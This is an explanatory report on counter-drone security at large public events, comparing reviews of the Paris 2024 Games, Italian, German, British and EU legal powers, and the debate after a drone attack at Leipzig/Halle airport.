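Two official reviews called the security of the Games a success, and neither review's summary mentions a counter-drone system that underperformed. *Bilan des jeux olympiques et paralympiques dans le domaine de la sécurité* (2025), by Martineau and Peu, two members of the Assemblée nationale, attributes the success mainly to the number of personnel. On each day of competition, 30,000 police and gendarmes, 10,000 soldiers and 16,000 private guards were on duty. The report's chapter on technology covers algorithmic video surveillance and body scanners but not drone defence.

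The other review comes from three government inspectorates. In *Retour d'expérience sur la sécurisation des Jeux olympiques et paralympiques*, Montiel, Letier and colleagues (2025) found that security problems had not disrupted a single sporting event. They still recommended a separate review of counter-drone work across all the services involved, and others of air operations and radio communications, all because of difficulties that could recur at a later event. The drone defence therefore probably had problems, but their summary does not describe them.

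The inspectors also warned against treating Paris as a model. The Games cost the interior ministry €1.16 billion over four years, and the ministry had to cut officers' summer leave drastically to put so many of them on the streets. A football league that plays every weekend cannot be protected in this way.

A law of May 2023 put the whole Paris region under the command of the city's police prefect, but only for the 2024 Games. The inspectors proposed allowing this again for exceptional events. They also wanted a small permanent team to coordinate security at large events, beginning with France's G7 presidency in 2026 and the Winter Olympics in the French Alps in 2030. In the autumn of 2025, France sent 35 specialists with a helicopter and counter-drone equipment to Denmark for a European summit.

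Private companies had a limited role. Around the airports of Nice and Marseille, Drone XTR supplied sensors with a range of 20 km and the security company Seris handled the alerts, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Counter-drone operations secure the skies above 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games*. Both worked for the state's air navigation service. A concert promoter can hire guards to watch the sky, but French law bars private individuals and companies from even owning a jammer.

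The radars bought or borrowed for Paris could detect a radio-silent drone, but PARADE, as the deputy described it, could stop such a drone only if the drone relied on GPS. The ministry's results include no case of a small drone being stopped by physical interception.

### Milan and Cortina, February 2026

Italy also ran security for its Winter Olympics as a state operation, with about 6,000 police officers, no-fly zones over the venues and support from the armed forces. The venues stretched from Milan to mountain valleys about 250 km away, so the defenders had to cover several small areas instead of one large one. Mountains make radar coverage harder because radar cannot detect a drone behind a ridge, and this matters most for radio-silent drones. The size of the deployment is not evidence of how many drones appeared or how well the sensors detected them.

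Italian organisers had no power to jam drones themselves. European Union rules, which also apply in France and Germany, keep jammers off the ordinary market because radio equipment must not cause harmful interference. The rules exempt only equipment used for purposes such as defence and public security.

### Who may act over a German city

In France, one command could direct every service. Germany has 16 state police forces and a federal police force of about 55,000, which guards borders, railways and airports. In autumn 2025, drone sightings twice shut down Munich airport, and politicians began to argue about who should have acted.

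In Germany, the state police are generally responsible for dealing with drones over a stadium or festival. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, explained in 2025 that state police normally deal with private and commercial drones, while the federal police are responsible only above places they already protect. Even the parliament building is not one of the federal police's responsibilities, ntv's *Dobrindt warnt vor Drohnenangriffen auf Bundestag* (2026) reported after an exchange of letters between the Bundestag's president and the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt. Berlin's police are therefore responsible for drones there.

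When the research service wrote, only Hesse and Rhineland-Palatinate had police laws with a specific power to stop drones. Officers in other states had to rely on the general power to avert danger, which has a stricter proportionality test. Other states have since added specific powers. Bavaria passed its *Gesetz zum Schutz vor Drohnenüberflügen*, a law on protection from drone overflights, in December 2025 (*Bayerisches Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt*, 2025).

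Brandenburg, the state around Berlin, followed in April 2026. Its parliament passed a law (Landtag Brandenburg, 2026) that lets police use "suitable technical means" against a drone, its controller or its control link, but only if other ways of averting the danger would be hopeless or much harder. Police may also use technical means to detect the danger.

The new federal police law has almost the same wording but goes further on force. Its section 39, as printed in the Bundestag interior committee's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), allows "suitable means, including weapons" and also covers unmanned vehicles on land and water. InternetUA's *У Німеччині розширили повноваження поліції, зокрема для протидії дронам* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on German television news, lists electromagnetic pulses, GPS jamming and physical force among the means.

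Both laws allow force against the drone itself as well as its radio link, so they cover radio-silent drones. Other methods must be hopeless or much harder before police can use force, but this condition is even easier to meet with a radio-silent drone because there is no link to jam and often no pilot to find. Neither clause requires 30 days' notice or a federal certificate for each officer, as the American rules do. Police forces still need nets or interceptors, and officers who know how to use them.

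The Bundestag voted for the federal law in July 2026, but a mishap in that vote meant it had to vote again. On 25 September the bill won the necessary majority of all members, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, agreed to it, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). It then needed only the president's signature and publication. DW's *Germany massively expands federal police powers* (2026) reported in July that experts had warned of constitutional challenges. However, the law also covers phone surveillance and the use of AI by police, and live facial recognition is likely to be more contentious than drones.

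### When soldiers may help

The German constitution keeps soldiers out of ordinary policing. They may defend the country and their own bases, and may help a state with natural disasters and especially grave accidents. Until 2026, soldiers helping a state were not allowed to use any means of stopping a drone, and the defence and interior ministers had to agree on the deployment, according to the government's explanation of its bill, published by the Bundestag.

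On 26 February 2026 the Bundestag changed the Aviation Security Act to let soldiers use jammers or weapons against a drone when civilian authorities ask for help, Reuters reported. The Bundesrat approved the change on 6 March, according to *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik* (Stemmler, 2026), an article in the left-wing daily *Junge Welt* that is sceptical of the drone debate.

| Where the drone is | Who is responsible | What they may use |
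|---|---|---|
| Over a stadium, festival or city square | State police | Depends on the state; in Brandenburg, suitable technical means |
| Over a railway or airport | Federal police, without removing the state police's powers | Suitable means, including weapons, under the new law |
| Over a military base | Armed forces | Force, whatever the drone's origin |
| Anywhere a state has asked for help against an especially grave danger | Armed forces, supporting the state | Jammers or weapons |

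A hobbyist's drone over a concert would hardly meet the test for calling in soldiers. An armed drone would, but nobody can request, approve and deploy a military unit in the about 90 seconds that World Cup officials had to decide. The change therefore helps protect a public event only if a state has foreseen the danger and put suitably equipped soldiers in place beforehand.

### The Leipzig drone and the argument over responsibility

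In early August 2026, someone flew a drone carrying military explosive into the wing of a Ukrainian transport aircraft at Leipzig/Halle airport, but the explosive did not go off. The airport's sensors had missed the drone, according to *Deutschland umgehend besser gegen Drohnen sichern* (2026), a motion by the opposition Greens (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen). Investigators later found antennas fixed to a tree near the airport, which the operators had presumably used to control the drone.

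If so, the drone probably had a radio link, and the sensors missed it anyway. A defence that misses a transmitting drone is unlikely to do better against one that sends no signal. The attack happened at an airport, where the federal police are clearly responsible, so it is better evidence of weak detection than of unclear police powers.

Most of the political argument has nevertheless been about powers. The Greens want the federal police to take charge of drone defence everywhere, with the states and the armed forces in support. They cite a 2012 decision in which the Federal Constitutional Court held that the federation's power over air traffic includes averting dangers that arise from air traffic itself. *Zwischen Luftverkehr und Gefahrenabwehr* (Thiel and Probst, 2025) treats the division of this power between the federation and the states as a separate legal problem.

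Whether the states remain responsible for dealing with a drone depends on the kind of danger it poses. A drone that might hit an airliner is an air traffic danger, but one carrying explosives towards a crowd could equally count as an ordinary crime committed from the air, which would leave the states responsible. The Greens call the constitutional position unproblematic, which is too confident for drones used to attack crowds.

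Daniel Günther, the premier of Schleswig-Holstein, wants soldiers to stop drones inside Germany and would consider changing the constitution, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Günther* (2026). In *Im Zweifel ist alles Verteidigung*, Groh (2026), a law professor at the armed forces' university in Munich, opposes both a constitutional change and a wider reading of the word "defence". She argues that the existing rules are good enough as long as police and soldiers practise for crises together.

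That word matters because soldiers need no request from a state when they are defending the country. *Rechtslage Inland* (2026), a page on the Bundeswehr's website, counts repelling any military threat, at home or abroad, as part of the armed forces' main task. But someone at a stadium who sees a drone on a screen cannot tell whether a foreign army, a criminal or a tourist sent it. A rule that depends on the sender is hard to apply before the drone has landed, so Groh's emphasis on joint exercises seems more useful for protecting crowds.

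The strongest argument for using the army concerns radio-silent drones. *Muss die Bundeswehr die Drohnenabwehr übernehmen?* (Volmer, 2026) quotes an expert who says that the police would be overwhelmed by fibre-optic drones, and perhaps by simpler ones too. This is plausible, since most police counter-drone equipment acts on radio signals. The army has more weapons that work by other means, but using them over a full stadium would also risk dropping debris on the crowd.

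More funding may resolve some of this. After the Leipzig attack, Dobrindt announced that he would double the federal police's counter-drone staff from 150 to 300. He also opened a drone research centre at Cochstedt in Saxony-Anhalt. Eikmanns (2026) complained in *Chaos bei Zuständigkeit bleibt* that responsibilities were still unclear. The Greens want a nationwide detection network that combines several methods, which could find radio-silent drones if it included radar. They also want every legal drone to broadcast its position, which would have the same limits as Remote ID.

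### What a German organiser may do

German law gives event organisers no special power against drones. In a resolution attached to the February amendment, the *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026), the Bundestag acknowledged that even the owners of power stations and waterworks have no explicit legal basis for detecting or stopping drones. It asked the government to examine whether these owners should get one. The resolution does not mention stadiums or festivals.

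Organisers could try to rely on an owner's right to decide who enters their property, or on the civil law rule that lets people damage an object that threatens them if the damage is necessary and not out of proportion to the danger. The Bundestag found it unclear how far these rules reach, partly because the airspace above private land is open to public traffic. A promoter who netted a drone would be relying on a court to agree afterwards that the danger was real. It is safer to put up cameras, agree on a contact with the state police before the event and let the police deal with the drone.

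### The United Kingdom

British police have had specific drone powers since the Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021. A constable can order a pilot to land, and can search people and vehicles for a drone used in certain offences. The Act also widened older police legislation so that a senior officer can authorise interference with a drone or its radio link to prevent such offences. To stop a radio-silent drone, the police would need that authorisation and equipment that does not depend on the drone's radio link. Organisers may not jam drones, because deliberate radio interference is a crime, but they can ask the Civil Aviation Authority to restrict the airspace and can watch it with their own cameras. In late 2025, the government promised to let soldiers bring down drones that threaten military bases, which would not protect stadiums. *Preparing for Hostile Drones in Urban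 Environments* (Townsend-Drake, 2024), written with advice from the Metropolitan Police, rated the domestic threat of terrorists using drones as relatively low. It also records that a Spanish court sentenced a jihadist in October 2022 for planning to attack a stadium with a drone during a major football match.

### The European Union's plans

The European Union has no force that could stop a drone over a crowd, and its plans concern products, testing and detection. In February 2026, the European Commission published an action plan that includes tighter rules on registering and identifying civilian drones, a label for trusted models, joint testing of counter-drone equipment and the use of 5G phone networks to detect drones. Joint testing would help cities, since the EU-funded COURAGEOUS project published its test method but not the scores. A 5G network that only detects drones connected to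 it would miss radio-silent ones, but masts that measure reflections, as radar does, could find them. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Europol sets out the future of drone use and threats*, Europol, the EU's police agency, has said that EU rules mainly address remotely piloted drones and give no clear guidelines for autonomous flight, including on human oversight. Its complaint that remote identification is not mandatory is overstated, because many drones have had to broadcast their identity in the EU since 2024. Most drones under 250 grams are exempt, however, as recreational ones are in the United States. The Commission's plan gives private organisers no new powers, so what they may do still depends on national law.
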